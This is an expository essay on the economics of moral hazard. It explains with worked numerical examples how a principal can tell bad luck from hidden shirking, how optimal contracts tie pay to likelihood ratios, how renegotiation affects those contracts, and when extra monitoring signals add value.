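# Telling bad luck from hidden shirking when only noisy outcomes are observed

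## Hidden effort, luck and what an outcome can show

The principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting good work from someone whose work one cannot watch. The *principal* delegates a task and bears its results, and the *agent* carries out the task. *The Economic Theory of Agency* (Ross, 1973) describes this relation as existing almost everywhere, including between employer and employee and between the state and the governed. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) adds the patient who cannot check how diligent the doctor is and the landlord who cannot watch the sharecropper. A recent survey, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), includes a brand that pays an AI agent according to how well its marketing campaign does.

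The problem arises only when the principal cannot see the agent's action and that action influences the result without fully determining it. Arrow points out that if the action did fully determine the result, the principal could work out the action from the result, and being unable to see it would hardly matter.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, has a small example with both features. The owner of a machine hires a repairman. His effort sets the average time the machine will run before it breaks down, and the owner earns money for as long as it runs. She sees when it stops, but not how carefully he worked. Running times follow an exponential distribution, which means that for a given level of effort the machine is as likely to fail in its hundredth hour as in its first. So a well-serviced machine can stop within a day, and a neglected one can run for years. Suppose good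 work gives an average of twelve months and poor work an average of six. The chance of a breakdown in the first month is then about 8% after good work and about 15% after poor work. An owner whose machine dies in week three has learned something, but not much. (The example has lasted: Tian, Sun and Duenyas (2021), in *Optimal contract for machine repair and maintenance*, study an agent whose unobserved effort both lengthens the time a machine runs and shortens the time it stands idle.)

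*Noise*, or luck, is everything outside the repairman's control that affects the breakdown date. His effort is a *hidden action* because he chooses it, she cannot see it, and it responds to incentives. Economists also call this situation moral hazard, a term from fire insurance, where a policy can make the holder less careful. A *hidden type* is a lasting trait, such as skill or goals, that the agent had before anyone hired him. A bonus can change how hard a repairman works this week, but not how skilled he is. The older name for the hidden-type problem is adverse selection. Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, explains the difference using an employer and a worker. The action is hidden if the employer knows the worker's ability but not his effort, and the type is hidden if the worker knows his own ability from the start and the employer does not.

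### The order of events

The standard model of hidden action runs in a fixed sequence:

1. The principal offers a contract, a rule that states the pay for each outcome she might see.
2. The agent accepts or walks away. If he accepts, he chooses his action.
3. Luck does its part.
4. Both parties see the outcome.
5. The principal pays what the rule prescribes.

Rasmusen notes that luck is determined after the agent acts, so an agent who shirks cannot know that good luck will hide it. For the same reason, a careful agent cannot protect himself from bad luck.

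The principal sets the rule before the agent acts, so the model needs *commitment*, meaning that she must be able to carry out the announced payment or penalty even when she would later prefer not to. Usually a court enforces her promise, so the rule can depend only on things a court can enforce. In Rasmusen's example, no court could enforce an agreement to pay a barber $50 for an especially good haircut and $10 otherwise. The agent is also free to refuse the job and to choose his own action, so the rule must leave him at least as well off as he would be elsewhere and make the action the principal wants the one he would choose for himself.

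Both parties also start with the same information. They know the odds, and the principal knows the agent's tastes, so she can predict what he will do from the rule. This is a stronger assumption than it looks.

### Why paying by results costs something

The problem is easy to solve when the agent does not mind risk. A landlord can charge a fixed rent and let the tenant keep the rest of the harvest. The tenant then gains the full value of every extra hour he works, so the landlord no longer needs to know how long he works. The owner of the machine could likewise lease it to the repairman for a flat fee.

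Most agents dislike risk, at least when the stakes are large relative to what they own. Arrow observes that the president of a large corporation can hardly be held personally responsible for the swings in its income. A *risk-averse* agent prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. Holmstrom's repairman gets satisfaction 2√w from pay of w, so he values a coin toss between 0 and 1 the same as a sure 1/4, although the toss pays 1/2 on average. Effort of a, which also denotes the average running time, reduces his satisfaction by a².

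If the owner could see the repairman's effort, she would write it into the contract. In Holmstrom's numerical version, she asks for effort of 1 and pays a flat 1/4. This is the *first-best*, the result attainable when the action is observable. When effort is hidden, flat pay gives him no reason to work, so pay has to rise with the running time x. The best available rule is (1/4 + x/2)². His satisfaction from that pay is 1/2 + x, which averages 1/2 + a when his effort is a. Subtracting the cost of effort, a², leaves 1/2 + a − a², which is largest at a = 1/2. He therefore works half as hard as in the first-best. This is the *second-best*, the best result possible when the action is hidden.

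At that effort his pay averages 5/16, but a sure wage of 1/4 would satisfy him equally. The owner therefore pays an extra 1/16, or 25% more than the sure wage, to have him bear a risk that she could have borne at no cost. Holmstrom's measure of welfare, which adds half the repairman's net satisfaction to the owner's profit, falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

Incentives can be expensive even when the agent is indifferent to risk. Dütting and colleagues assume such an agent but rule out payments to him below zero, so he cannot buy the job for a flat fee. In their worked example, the most productive action is worth 4 after its cost, but the best contract leaves the principal only 3.5. The agent would have taken the job for no gain after his costs, but he gets the other 0.5 because a smaller reward would not make the harder action worthwhile for him.

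Prendergast's *The Tenuous Trade-off between Risk and Incentives* reports that measures of uncertainty and the strength of incentives seem, if anything, to rise together, whereas the reasoning above would predict weaker incentives in riskier jobs. Something other than the cost of risk probably explains much of the difference in incentives between real jobs, though this doesn't suggest that agents bear risk without compensation.

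### From states of the world to probabilities

In the early formal papers, the outcome was a function of the agent's act and the state of the world. Hart and Holmstrom (1986), in *The Theory of Contracts*, trace this version to Robert Wilson in 1969, Michael Spence and Richard Zeckhauser in 1971, and Ross in 1973. In the mid-1970s, James Mirrlees dropped the state of the world and treated the agent as choosing a probability distribution over outcomes, so that hard work is one distribution and shirking another. His best-known paper on the subject, *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees, 1999), dates from 1975 but was not published until 1999. Holmstrom used Mirrlees's formulation in 1979. In the same journal issue, Shavell (1979), in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*, also asked how pay should depend on the outcome and on imperfect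 information about what the agent did.

Mirrlees's change turns the outcome into a sample from one of several known distributions, and statisticians have standard tools for inferring which one it came from.

### What one failure shows

Suppose diligent agents fail 10% of the time, shirkers fail 30% of the time, and 5% of all agents shirk. If an agent fails, how likely is it that he shirked?

Among 1,000 such agents the expected counts are:

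| | Fail | Succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Shirking | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| All | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Of the 110 agents who fail, 15 (about 14%) shirked. A shirker is three times as likely to fail as a diligent agent, but there are so many more diligent agents that they still account for about six in seven failures.

The *prior* in this calculation is the probability of shirking before anyone sees the result, here 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result under one hypothesis about the agent divided by its probability under another, here 30% divided by 10%, or 3. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, which gives odds of 3 to 19, the same 13.6%. A single failure would make shirking more likely than not only if more than a quarter of agents were shirkers to begin with.

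The probability that an agent took a particular action, given the outcome, depends on the principal's prior as well as the likelihood ratio. Dütting and colleagues describe an outcome that occurs half the time under a lower-effort action and one time in six under a higher-effort one, and remark that a principal who sees it should think the lower-effort action more likely. That is right if she thought the two actions equally likely beforehand. If she had thought the higher-effort action four times as likely, it would still be the better guess, at odds of 4 to 3.

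A principal who treats every failure as proof of shirking will make two kinds of mistake. She will judge 10% of diligent agents to have shirked (a *false alarm*) and 70% of shirkers to have been diligent (a *missed detection*). In the table, that makes 95 false alarms and 35 missed detections, or 130 errors in all. If she never accused anyone, she would make only 50 errors. Which policy is better depends on how bad each kind of error is, as well as how often it occurs.

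How much an outcome reveals depends little on how good or bad it is. In a game from Rasmusen, investors fund a Broadway producer who may embezzle. A flop loses 100 whether he stole or not. A hit earns 500 if he was honest and 100 if he stole. A profit of 100 therefore proves theft, while a flop, the investors' worst result, is no evidence either way because it is equally probable whether or not he stole (a likelihood ratio of 1).

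The owner can never get proof of that kind from the repairman's machine. If the machine lasts six months on average after poor work and twelve after careful work, an immediate breakdown is only twice as probable after poor work, and any later breakdown is weaker evidence against him. An owner who starts with a 5% suspicion of poor work can therefore reach at most 9.5%. Evidence of careful work has no such limit, because it grows stronger the longer the machine lasts. A lifetime of exactly three years is about ten times as probable after careful work as after poor work.

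### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A reader can use the table to infer whether the agent shirked. But a principal often needs to answer a different question, which depends on different numbers.

One such question, *deterrence*, is which outcomes to penalize so that effort is worth the agent's while. Suppose careful work costs the agent the equivalent of 1 in money, he does not mind risk, and each failure brings a fine of P. A diligent agent pays 0.1P in fines on average and a shirker pays 0.3P. Careful work is worthwhile once the difference, 0.2P, is at least 1, so a fine of 5 is enough. This calculation does not use the 5% share of shirkers. If the fine deters everyone from shirking, everyone who pays it has worked carefully. A diligent agent still pays 0.5 in fines on average, and if the job was only just worth taking before, he will want that amount added to his base pay, and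 more if he dislikes risk.

That last consequence is odd, but it follows from the standard model. The principal chose the pay rule and can predict how the agent will respond, so she learns nothing about the agent's effort from the outcome. Hart and Holmstrom write that agency "is not an inference problem in a strict statistical sense". Yet the best contract still ties pay to the likelihood ratio, as if she were inferring effort from the outcome. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström still calls this "quite surprising".

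The remaining question is *selection*, meaning what kind of agent this is and whether the principal should keep him. Suppose the 5% are clumsy rather than lazy, and fail 30% of the time whatever they earn, so no fine will improve them. An agent who has just failed is 13.6% likely to be clumsy, so his chance of failing next time is 12.7%, against 11% for a new agent drawn from the same pool. If replacing him is cheap enough, the principal should do it, even though he is very probably competent and one failure is far too little evidence to justify an accusation.

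Political scientists and economists draw the same distinction when they study elections. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, contrasts selecting good types with sanctioning poor performance. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, write that accountability lets the public both "screen and discipline" its officials.

Economists have developed methods for different questions on this list. Incentive pay and audits are mainly for deterrence. Statistical searches for cheating in data are for inference. A long record can be used for inference if it reveals a choice, or for selection if it reveals a trait.

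A single policy often has several effects at once. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) describes Edward Lazear's study of an auto glass company that moved its workers from fixed pay to piece rates. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the gain came from the effect of incentives on the average worker, and the other half came from more productive people choosing to work there. An owner who saw only the 44% rise could not have told how much of it came from effort.

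## Why the best contract punishes an agent known to have worked hard

Suppose an agent takes on a project that will either succeed or fail. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works and 0.4 if he shirks. A wage of w gives him √w units of satisfaction, working lowers his satisfaction by 2 units, and another job would give him 10 units. The principal does not mind risk, and she wants him to work.

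If she could see his effort, she would pay him a flat 144 for working. That gives him a utility of 12, or 10 after the cost of effort, so he takes the job. The best contract she can write without seeing his effort pays 169 for success and 64 for failure. Under that contract he works, and she knows it, but one time in five he is unlucky and gets 64 anyway.

### Finding the cheapest contract

The principal's problem is to find the pay rule with the lowest average cost that meets two conditions. The *participation constraint* is that the agent does at least as well as he would elsewhere. The *incentive constraint* is that he does at least as well by working as by shirking. If success gives him satisfaction a and failure gives him b, the conditions are:

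- Participation: 0.8a + 0.2b − 2 ≥ 10
- Incentive: 0.8a + 0.2b − 2 ≥ 0.4a + 0.6b

Effort raises the chance of success by 0.4 and has a disutility of 2, so the incentive constraint reduces to a − b ≥ 5. A wider gap would only expose the agent to more risk, and a higher average utility would only raise the expected wage, so both constraints hold with equality in the best contract. That gives a = 13 and b = 8, which we square to get wages of 169 for success and 64 for failure. The average wage is 148, which is 4 more than the flat wage of 144 because the agent must be compensated for bearing risk.

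Hidden effort can also change what the principal asks for. An agent who doesn't have to work costs her only 100, so effort adds 44 to the wage bill if she can see it and 48 if she can't. Suppose success is worth 115 more to her than failure. Effort then earns her an extra 46 on average, so she would pay for it if she could see it but not if she couldn't.

### Why pay follows the evidence

Most jobs have more than two possible outcomes. For an agent who chooses between high effort (H) and low effort (L), Holmström's Nobel lecture gives a condition that the best pay rule s(x) meets at every outcome x:

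1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − fL(x)/fH(x)]

- u′(s(x)) is the extra satisfaction the agent gets from a little more money at that outcome. Its inverse, 1/u′(s(x)), is therefore what the principal pays to give him one more unit of satisfaction.
- fH(x) and fL(x) are the probabilities of the outcome under high and low effort. Their ratio, fL(x)/fH(x), is the likelihood ratio, and it is above 1 when the outcome is evidence of shirking.
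- λ is the rate at which the average wage bill would rise if the agent demanded more satisfaction to take the job.
- μ is the rate at which the wage bill would rise if shirking became more tempting.

The condition comes from balancing cost and benefit at a single outcome. Suppose the principal gives the agent one more unit of satisfaction whenever x occurs. She pays 1/u′(s(x)) for it with probability fH(x), since he works. The extra unit makes the job more attractive by fH(x), which is worth λ per unit to her, and makes working more attractive relative to shirking by fH(x) − fL(x), which is worth μ per unit. In the best contract the expected cost equals the total benefit, and dividing both sides by fH(x) gives the formula.

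With square-root satisfaction, 1/u′ is twice the square root of the wage, so it is 26 after success and 16 after failure. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for success and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for failure. Substituting these values into the formula gives 26 = λ + 0.5μ and 16 = λ − 2μ, so λ = 24 and μ = 4. If μ were 0, pay would be the same at every outcome and the agent would shirk.

Setting μ to 0 while keeping λ at 24 gives a flat wage of 144. The contract pays 25 more than that for success and 80 less for failure. The agent's satisfaction rises by 1 or falls by 4, in proportion to 1 − fL(x)/fH(x), which is 0.5 for success and −2 for failure. Failure changes his pay more because it is stronger evidence.

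Holmstrom had found the same pattern in 1979 for effort that varies continuously. Pay departs from pure risk sharing in proportion to how strongly a statistician would infer from the outcome that the agent had not done what he was supposed to do.

This can produce strange contracts. Suppose a salesman usually sells about 10 units in a bad month and 20 in a good one, and effort adds 2. Sales of 20 then suggest a good month and a lazy salesman, while sales of 12 suggest a bad month and a hard-working one, so the formula pays him more for selling 12 than for selling 20. Nobody writes contracts like that, and Holmström notes that one reason may be that the agent could destroy some of his output. He also concedes that the basic model cannot explain why piece rates are so common, since different jobs are unlikely to have similar likelihood ratios.

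### What there is to infer

Suppose the principal hires 1,000 agents on the 169/64 contract. All of them work and about 200 fail. A failure is three times as probable for a shirker, but she could predict that everyone would work, so the prior odds of shirking are zero, and three times zero is still zero. Each of the 200 gets 64, and she knows that each of them was unlucky. (Repeated dealings have the same feature: colluding firms can fight price wars although none of them has cheated, and Ariel Rubinstein's lenient policy keeps such punishments rare.)

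Holmström acknowledged the difficulty in a footnote to the 1979 paper, where he wrote that reading the formula as inference is "not quite accurate" but "corresponds well with reasoning in practice". He was blunter in his Nobel lecture: "there is nothing to infer at the time the outcome is realized."

The likelihood ratio matters because it determines how much deterrence the principal gets for a given harm to a diligent agent. Suppose she reduces his satisfaction by P units after outcomes that have probability q if he works and kq if he shirks, where k is the likelihood ratio. Shirking then increases his average loss by (k − 1)qP, which must be at least c, the disutility of effort, to deter him. His average loss when he works, qP, is therefore at least c/(k − 1).

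In the example, c is 2 and k is 3, so a diligent agent loses at least 1 unit on average (here, 5 units a fifth of the time). The principal has to add that unit to his base pay, so he gets 13 for success instead of 12. Even if she didn't suspect him of shirking, she would punish a different outcome if it had a higher k, because the same deterrence would then cost her less.

### If the principal can change her mind

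The contract works only if the principal can commit to it. Once the agent has worked, but before anyone knows the result, his contract is a gamble that he values at 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as a sure wage of 144. It costs the principal 148 on average, so replacing it with a sure 145 would make both strictly better off. The prospect of such a deal "makes a joke of the original contract" (Rasmusen 2005, *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*), because an agent who foresees it expects the same sure wage whether he works or not, and so has no reason to work.

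This temptation ends when the result arrives, because raising the agent's pay after that only loses the principal money. But if the punishment destroys something of value, she will be tempted to relent even then. In an example from Rasmusen, a bank lends a consumer 11 to buy a car that is worth 12 to him and only 7 to the bank. He can work and repay 12, or take it easy and earn 8. If the bank always repossesses the car after a default, he works and repays, and the bank makes a profit of 1. But a bank that is free to bargain would rather accept his 8 than take back a car worth 7. Knowing this, he would take it easy, and the bank would lose 3, so it refuses to lend. Raising the agreed repayment doesn't help, because he will never pay more than 8. Rasmusen suggests that this may be why American judges are less willing than the public to punish criminals, since by the time of the trial a longer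 sentence can no longer deter that crime.

*Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard* (Bozzoli and Pommey, 2026) studies a principal who doesn't learn what continuing her project would cost until after the agent has put in his effort. She has to weigh her freedom to leave the project against his incentive to work.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, analyzed what happens when the principal cannot promise to leave the contract alone. If the agent were certain to work, the principal would offer him the sure wage once he had done so, and, expecting this, he would shirk. In equilibrium he therefore randomizes over effort, and she offers him a choice between safe pay, intended for an agent who has shirked, and risky pay, intended for one who has worked.

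In the example, the safe pay is 100 and the risky pay is 169 or 64. If the principal made the risky pay a little safer, shirkers would want it too, so she would also have to raise the safe pay. For each unit of satisfaction she adds to the safe pay, she loses about 20 if the agent shirked and saves about 4 if he worked. She will therefore leave the contract unchanged only if the odds that he worked are at most 5 to 1, which caps the probability of effort at 5/6. A working paper with the same title, Fudenberg and Tirole (1988), gives the general formula for this cap. She can raise the cap to 11/13 by giving the agent one more unit of satisfaction than he needs, which is worth doing if success is valuable enough.

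The working paper shows that small private differences in how much agents dislike effort have the same effect as a literal coin toss by the agent, because those who dislike effort most will shirk.

With renegotiation, the principal again has to infer whether the agent worked hard, but only while the two sides are bargaining. An outsider who knew that the agent works hard with probability 5/6 and saw a failure would put the chance of shirking at 3 in 8. But the principal has also seen which pay the agent chose. Shirkers chose the safe pay, so it is still true that everyone who ends up with 64 worked hard.

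All of this assumes that the principal makes the new offer. If the agent makes it, the original contract can survive, because asking for safer pay looks like admitting to shirking. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, shows that this exception is fragile. If the number of bargaining rounds is known and the principal makes even one of the offers, the outcome is the one with randomized effort. If nobody knows which round will be the last, the problem gets worse, because an agent who chooses the risky pay effectively reveals that he worked, and the principal may have time to offer him something safer before the result comes in.

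Renegotiation can also help the principal. Hermalin and Katz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*, consider a principal who sees a signal of the agent's effort but could not prove it in court. Suppose she sees his effort perfectly and can make him a final offer before the result arrives. If he worked, he will give up the 169/64 contract for a sure 144. If he shirked, the contract gives him an expected utility of only 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 8 = 10, so he will give it up for 100. He therefore still has a reason to work, and she pays him 144 whatever the result, as she would if she could write effort into the contract, so he never receives 64.

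Edlin and Hermalin (2001), in *Implementing the First Best in an Agency Relationship with Renegotiation*, corrected Hermalin and Katz's proof for the case where the two sides share the bargaining power. Their version may need a much larger gap between the two wages. It can also fail under some kinds of bargaining, for instance if hard work leaves the agent too tired to negotiate. In an earlier paper, *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems*, they warned that when the signal is noisy, courts might consider the necessary terms punitive and refuse to enforce them.

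A principal who saw the agent work can forgive his failure without weakening his incentives. But if she only deduced that he must have worked, forgiving him destroys his incentives, because her deduction was sound only if she was going to punish failure.

### When hidden effort costs nothing

Holmström lists three cases in which the principal does as well as if she could see the effort. One is a job without noise, where she can pay only for the right result. Another is a job where the agent does not mind risk. He still loses 1 unit on average when he works, but raising his base pay by 1 unit fully compensates him, since he needs nothing extra for bearing the risk.

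The remaining case is a job in which some outcomes are possible only for a shirker. Suppose the result is the agent's effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the principal wants effort of 3. A diligent agent always scores between 3 and 4. An agent who puts in only 2.5 scores below 3 half the time, and any such score proves he shirked. The principal can pay a flat wage for 3 or more and threaten a severe penalty for anything lower, and a diligent agent will never suffer the penalty. In the formula, k is infinite and the diligent agent's average loss is zero.

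Mirrlees discovered that the principal can get almost the same result without any proof. Suppose luck follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Even an agent who works hard can then get a very bad result, but the worse the result, the stronger the evidence of shirking. The principal can pay a flat wage for results above a very low cutoff and impose a severe penalty for results below it. The table shows what this requires if working hard reduces the agent's satisfaction by 2 units and shirking lowers the average result by one standard deviation. The last two columns are in units of satisfaction.

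| Cutoff, in standard deviations below a worker's average | Workers punished | Shirkers punished | Penalty needed | Worker's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 6 | 15 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 44 | 93 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 32,000 | 64,000 | 0.02 |

As the cutoff falls, the penalty grows without limit, but the chance of penalizing a diligent agent shrinks even faster. Mirrlees proved that contracts can come arbitrarily close to the first-best. No contract is best in this case, because a lower cutoff with a harsher penalty always does a little better.

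Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. It assumes that the agent always has more to lose. The agent in the running example has only about 12 units of satisfaction to lose, which is less than even the mildest penalty in the table. Holmström's example also assumes that the agent controls only his average result. A saleswoman who sees near the end of the month that she will miss her target may push sales into the next month, and a contract with a single cutoff encourages this.

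How much the penalties cost a careful agent depends heavily on how luck is distributed. Suppose the repairman's machine lasts twelve months on average after good work and six after poor work. A breakdown at any given time is then at most twice as probable after poor work as after good work, so k is at most 2. Penalties for early breakdowns that were strong enough to motivate good work would then cost a careful repairman at least as much on average as the extra effort, however rare and severe the owner made them.

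### A price or a verdict

It looks unjust to cut someone's pay when you know they did nothing wrong. Rasmusen mentions an old rule that sailors received no wages if their ship was wrecked, even if they had fought to save it. Oliver Wendell Holmes conjectured in 1881 that the rule was meant to stop sailors from taking to the lifeboats too early.

One defense is that the principal isn't accusing the agent of anything when she pays him the lower wage of 64. He accepted that risk when he signed, knowing the odds. He values the contract as much as a sure 144, and four times out of five he gets 169. A shopkeeper whose takings fall in a wet summer has also done nothing wrong, and few people would say that anyone had punished him.

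The defense is reasonable for the 169/64 contract, but it depends on the agent having had a real alternative, having understood the odds, and losing only money. It is weaker when the penalty is dismissal, because the next employer may well conclude that the agent shirked. That conclusion would be wrong if the contract had worked as intended, because all the agents would have worked hard and the penalized ones would just have been unlucky.

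Criminal punishment *is* a verdict, and the theory's advice can be hard to accept there. Rasmusen points out that if the evidence for murder is usually less convincing than the evidence for embezzlement, the same reasoning could easily lead to a lighter penalty for murder, which conflicts with the common idea that punishment should match the harm done.

Mirrlees's penalties are hard to defend even as terms of a voluntary exchange. The contract in the last row of the table ruins one diligent agent in 3.5 million and gives each diligent agent about 0.02 units of satisfaction as compensation for the risk. By assumption, every agent would accept this contract, but the one it ruined probably wouldn't think the compensation was enough.

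## Which extra information helps to judge effort

In the 169/64 example, the principal pays 148 on average for work that would cost her 144 if she could watch it. She could save part of the difference by looking at something besides the outcome, such as a supervisor's impression, a customer's complaint or a weather report. Holmstrom worked out in 1979 which of these would help, a result economists call the *informativeness principle*.

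### The principle and its proof

Let x be the outcome, a the agent's effort, and y an extra signal that costs nothing and that both sides can see. Let f(x, y; a) be the probability of seeing x and y together when effort is a. The signal is *uninformative* if this probability splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

Effort appears only in h, and the signal only in g. When the principal compares two levels of effort, g cancels out of the likelihood ratio, which then depends on x alone. In this case x is a *sufficient statistic* for the pair (x, y) with respect to a, meaning that once x is known, y adds no information about effort. According to the informativeness principle, a costless signal allows a contract that is strictly better for both sides if and only if x is not a sufficient statistic for (x, y).

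Suppose customers complain after 70% of failures and 10% of successes, however hard the agent worked. Shirkers get more complaints, but only because they fail more often. A principal who already knows that the project failed learns nothing about effort from a complaint.

The principal can replace any contract that uses customer complaints with one that ignores them. For each outcome, she pays the agent the sure amount that he values as much as the gamble on whether a customer complains. The odds of a complaint after a given outcome don't depend on effort, so he is as well off as before at every level of effort and makes the same choice. Since he dislikes risk, the sure payment costs her no more than the gamble did.

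Suppose a supervisor walks past once and judges whether the agent looks busy. The chance that he says yes is 55% if the agent is working and 50% if the agent is shirking, whatever the outcome. His judgment is barely better than a coin toss, so tying pay to it might seem to add more risk than it is worth.

But the principal can make the stakes small. Suppose she gives the agent 0.45δ extra units of satisfaction if he looks busy and takes away 0.55δ if he doesn't. An agent who works breaks even on this bet on average, while a shirker loses 0.05δ, so the bet slightly deters shirking. The gap between his satisfaction after success and after failure can then shrink from 5 to 5 − 0.125δ. The average wage is 148 − 0.2δ + 0.25δ². The saving is proportional to the size of the bet and the cost of the added risk is proportional to its square, so a small enough bet always lowers the average wage. The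 best δ is 0.4, which saves 0.04. Letting the size of the bet also depend on the outcome would save 0.08.

Holmstrom's general proof works the same way. At a given outcome, the principal moves a little pay toward the signals that are relatively more likely when effort is higher, and keeps average pay the same. The agent's pay did not depend on the signal before, so the first small gamble costs him almost nothing, while the gain in incentives is proportional to its size. A noisier signal gives a smaller gain, but never zero. (Shavell proved this half of the result independently.)

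### Evidence about luck

Some signals help even though the agent has no influence over them. Suppose a disaster strikes one project in ten and makes it fail whatever the agent does. To keep the overall odds unchanged, let the other projects succeed with probability 8/9 if he works and 4/9 if he shirks. A disaster is equally likely in both cases, so knowing whether one occurred doesn't by itself help to judge effort, but it does help to interpret a failure. A failure without a disaster has probability 10% if he works and 50% if he shirks, a likelihood ratio of 5, while a failure with a disaster has a ratio of 1. The best contract pays about 158 for success, about 57 for a failure without a disaster, and the flat wage of 144 after a disaster.

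| What the principal sees | Average wage |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 148 |
| Outcome and customer complaints | 148 |
| Outcome and supervisor's impression | 147.92 |
| Outcome and disaster reports | 146.22 |
| Effort itself | 144 |

Holmstrom remarks that in theory there is no distinction between signals about the agent's action and signals about luck, because the outcome depends on both. The same test of sufficiency applies to both kinds of signal, and to the results of other agents who faced the same conditions. It implies that an oil executive's pay should not rise just because the oil price did, although pay often does rise for that reason.

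His repairman example shows how large the benefit can be. With only one part that could fail, the best contract paid (1/4 + x/2)² for a running time of x, which led to effort of 1/2 and a cost of risk of 1/16. Now suppose there is also a second part, which the repairman can't influence, and the owner still wants effort of 1/2. On its own, the second part would last 1/2 on average, the same as the repairman's part does at that effort.

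If she can't tell which part failed, her best contract pays 4x². His pay then averages 1/2, but a sure wage of 1/4 would satisfy him equally, so the cost of risk rises to 1/4. If a mechanic can tell her which part failed, she should pay x² when it was the repairman's part and (1/2 + x)² when it was the other one. His pay then averages 3/8, so the cost of risk halves to 1/8. In general, the mechanic's report divides the cost of risk by 1 + a/k, where k is the average life of the other part, so the report matters more when the other part fails often.

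His pay rises with the running time even when the other part caused the failure, because a long run before that part broke is evidence that his own part was in good condition. If the other part breaks at once, there is no evidence about his work, and he gets the sure wage of 1/4.

The same reasoning helps explain why accident insurance often has a *deductible*. Suppose careful drivers have an accident in 5% of years and careless ones in 10%, but care has no effect on how bad an accident is. Every accident then has a likelihood ratio of 2, whether the damage is 300 or 30,000, so once the insurer knows that an accident happened, the size of the loss is no further evidence about care. Holmstrom proves that the best policy for an insurer who doesn't mind risk is then a pure deductible, where the driver pays the same fixed amount after any accident and the insurer pays the rest. Drivers won't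 claim for damage smaller than the deductible. If careless driving also makes accidents worse, a large loss is stronger evidence of carelessness and the driver should usually bear more of it. Arrow had already derived deductibles without hidden carelessness, from causes such as the insurer's markup on premiums.

### What the principle leaves out

The principle determines whether a signal has value, but not how much. The supervisor's impression is worth 0.08 to the principal, so she should not pay him more than that to walk past. She can save money by gathering the extra signal only after bad outcomes, or at random, as auditors do.

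Information can be expensive to use even when the principal already has it. Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, consider call centers, where software turns recordings of calls into ratings such as "satisfactory". They assume that finer ratings cost more to produce. The best system then ranks the data by likelihood ratio and divides the ranking into a few grades. The loss can be small. In their simplest example, the best pass-or-fail rating costs 12.5% more in wages than using all the data, and the best three-grade scale about 4% more.

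Holmstrom adds that an informative signal may be useless if the principal must use a simple contract, such as linear pay. In his model, the agent also makes only one kind of effort, whereas a cashier who earns more for scanning quickly may become less friendly to customers. Li and Yang find that spending on measuring each task should increase with the agent's temptation to neglect it, so better data on scanning speed can affect how much the shop should spend on measuring friendliness.

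Holmstrom's proof also has a gap. It uses the *first-order approach*, a calculus shortcut that checks only that the agent would not gain from slightly more or slightly less effort. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018) show in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* that this can pick out the wrong signals, because the agent may be most tempted to do something quite different. For example, a manager may be tempted to spend the firm's money on a pet project. A record of his hours in the office is evidence about laziness, but he would put in the same hours on the pet project, so paying him for hours would not stop him.

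Their corrected condition is that the signal must be *globally informative*, meaning that for every alternative action, it changes the likelihood ratio between that action and the intended one. A signal can meet this condition and still have no value. In their counterexample, there are two equally tempting ways to shirk. One halves the chance of a success accompanied by signal A, and the other does the same for signal B. Paying more for successes with A deters the first kind of shirking but encourages the second by exactly as much, so the best contract ignores the signal. Any slight change in the odds or the costs would break the tie, and Chaigneau and colleagues prove that a globally informative signal has value in all but such exceptional cases, provided that being unable to observe effort costs the principal something. I think the principle holds up well after this correction, but a principal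 who applies it has to know what her agent is tempted to do.

### When only the principal sees the evidence

The principle also assumes that both sides can see the signal and write it into the contract. Zhu (2019), in *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?*, studies a principal who sees the signal privately and can report whatever she likes.

Suppose working lowers the agent's satisfaction by 2 units. Serious mistakes happen to 1% of workers and 10% of shirkers, and minor slips happen to 40% of workers and 60% of shirkers. If the principal punishes only serious mistakes, the penalty has to be 22 units to motivate effort, but a diligent agent loses only 0.22 units on average. If she punishes the agent when either happens, a penalty of 8.5 units is enough, because effort now reduces the chance of punishment by 23 percentage points instead of 9. But two in five diligent agents are then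 punished, and their average loss rises to about 3.5 units across all diligent agents.

Zhu calls the first property of the broader rule strong *incentive power* and the second weak *statistical power*. If the signals were public, the contract could ignore minor slips. If they are private, the principal will want to punish every bad sign once the penalty is fixed, because this gets the most effort for a given penalty. The agent foresees this and will accept only a contract with a small penalty, or none. In Zhu's main example, the principal first sees only a signal of rare, serious failures and gets positive effort. When a continuous stream of very noisy data is added, the best contract becomes a flat wage and the agent makes no effort.

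This result depends on how much the principal can commit to. In earlier models of private monitoring, she could commit to a sensible reporting rule, and better information never hurt. Zhu argues that such commitment is implausible. A firm that cannot commit may do better to evaluate overall performance occasionally than to collect data all the time. The published version, *Better monitoring …Worse outcome?* (Zhu, 2024), applies the argument to new workplace technologies whose data firms use at their own discretion.

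### Many signals and a lenient test

*Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) points out that the informativeness principle can compare a set of signals only with a larger set that includes it. A principal therefore can't use the informativeness principle to decide which of two monitoring systems to buy when neither provides all the signals of the other. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, answer that question for principals who have a lot of data.

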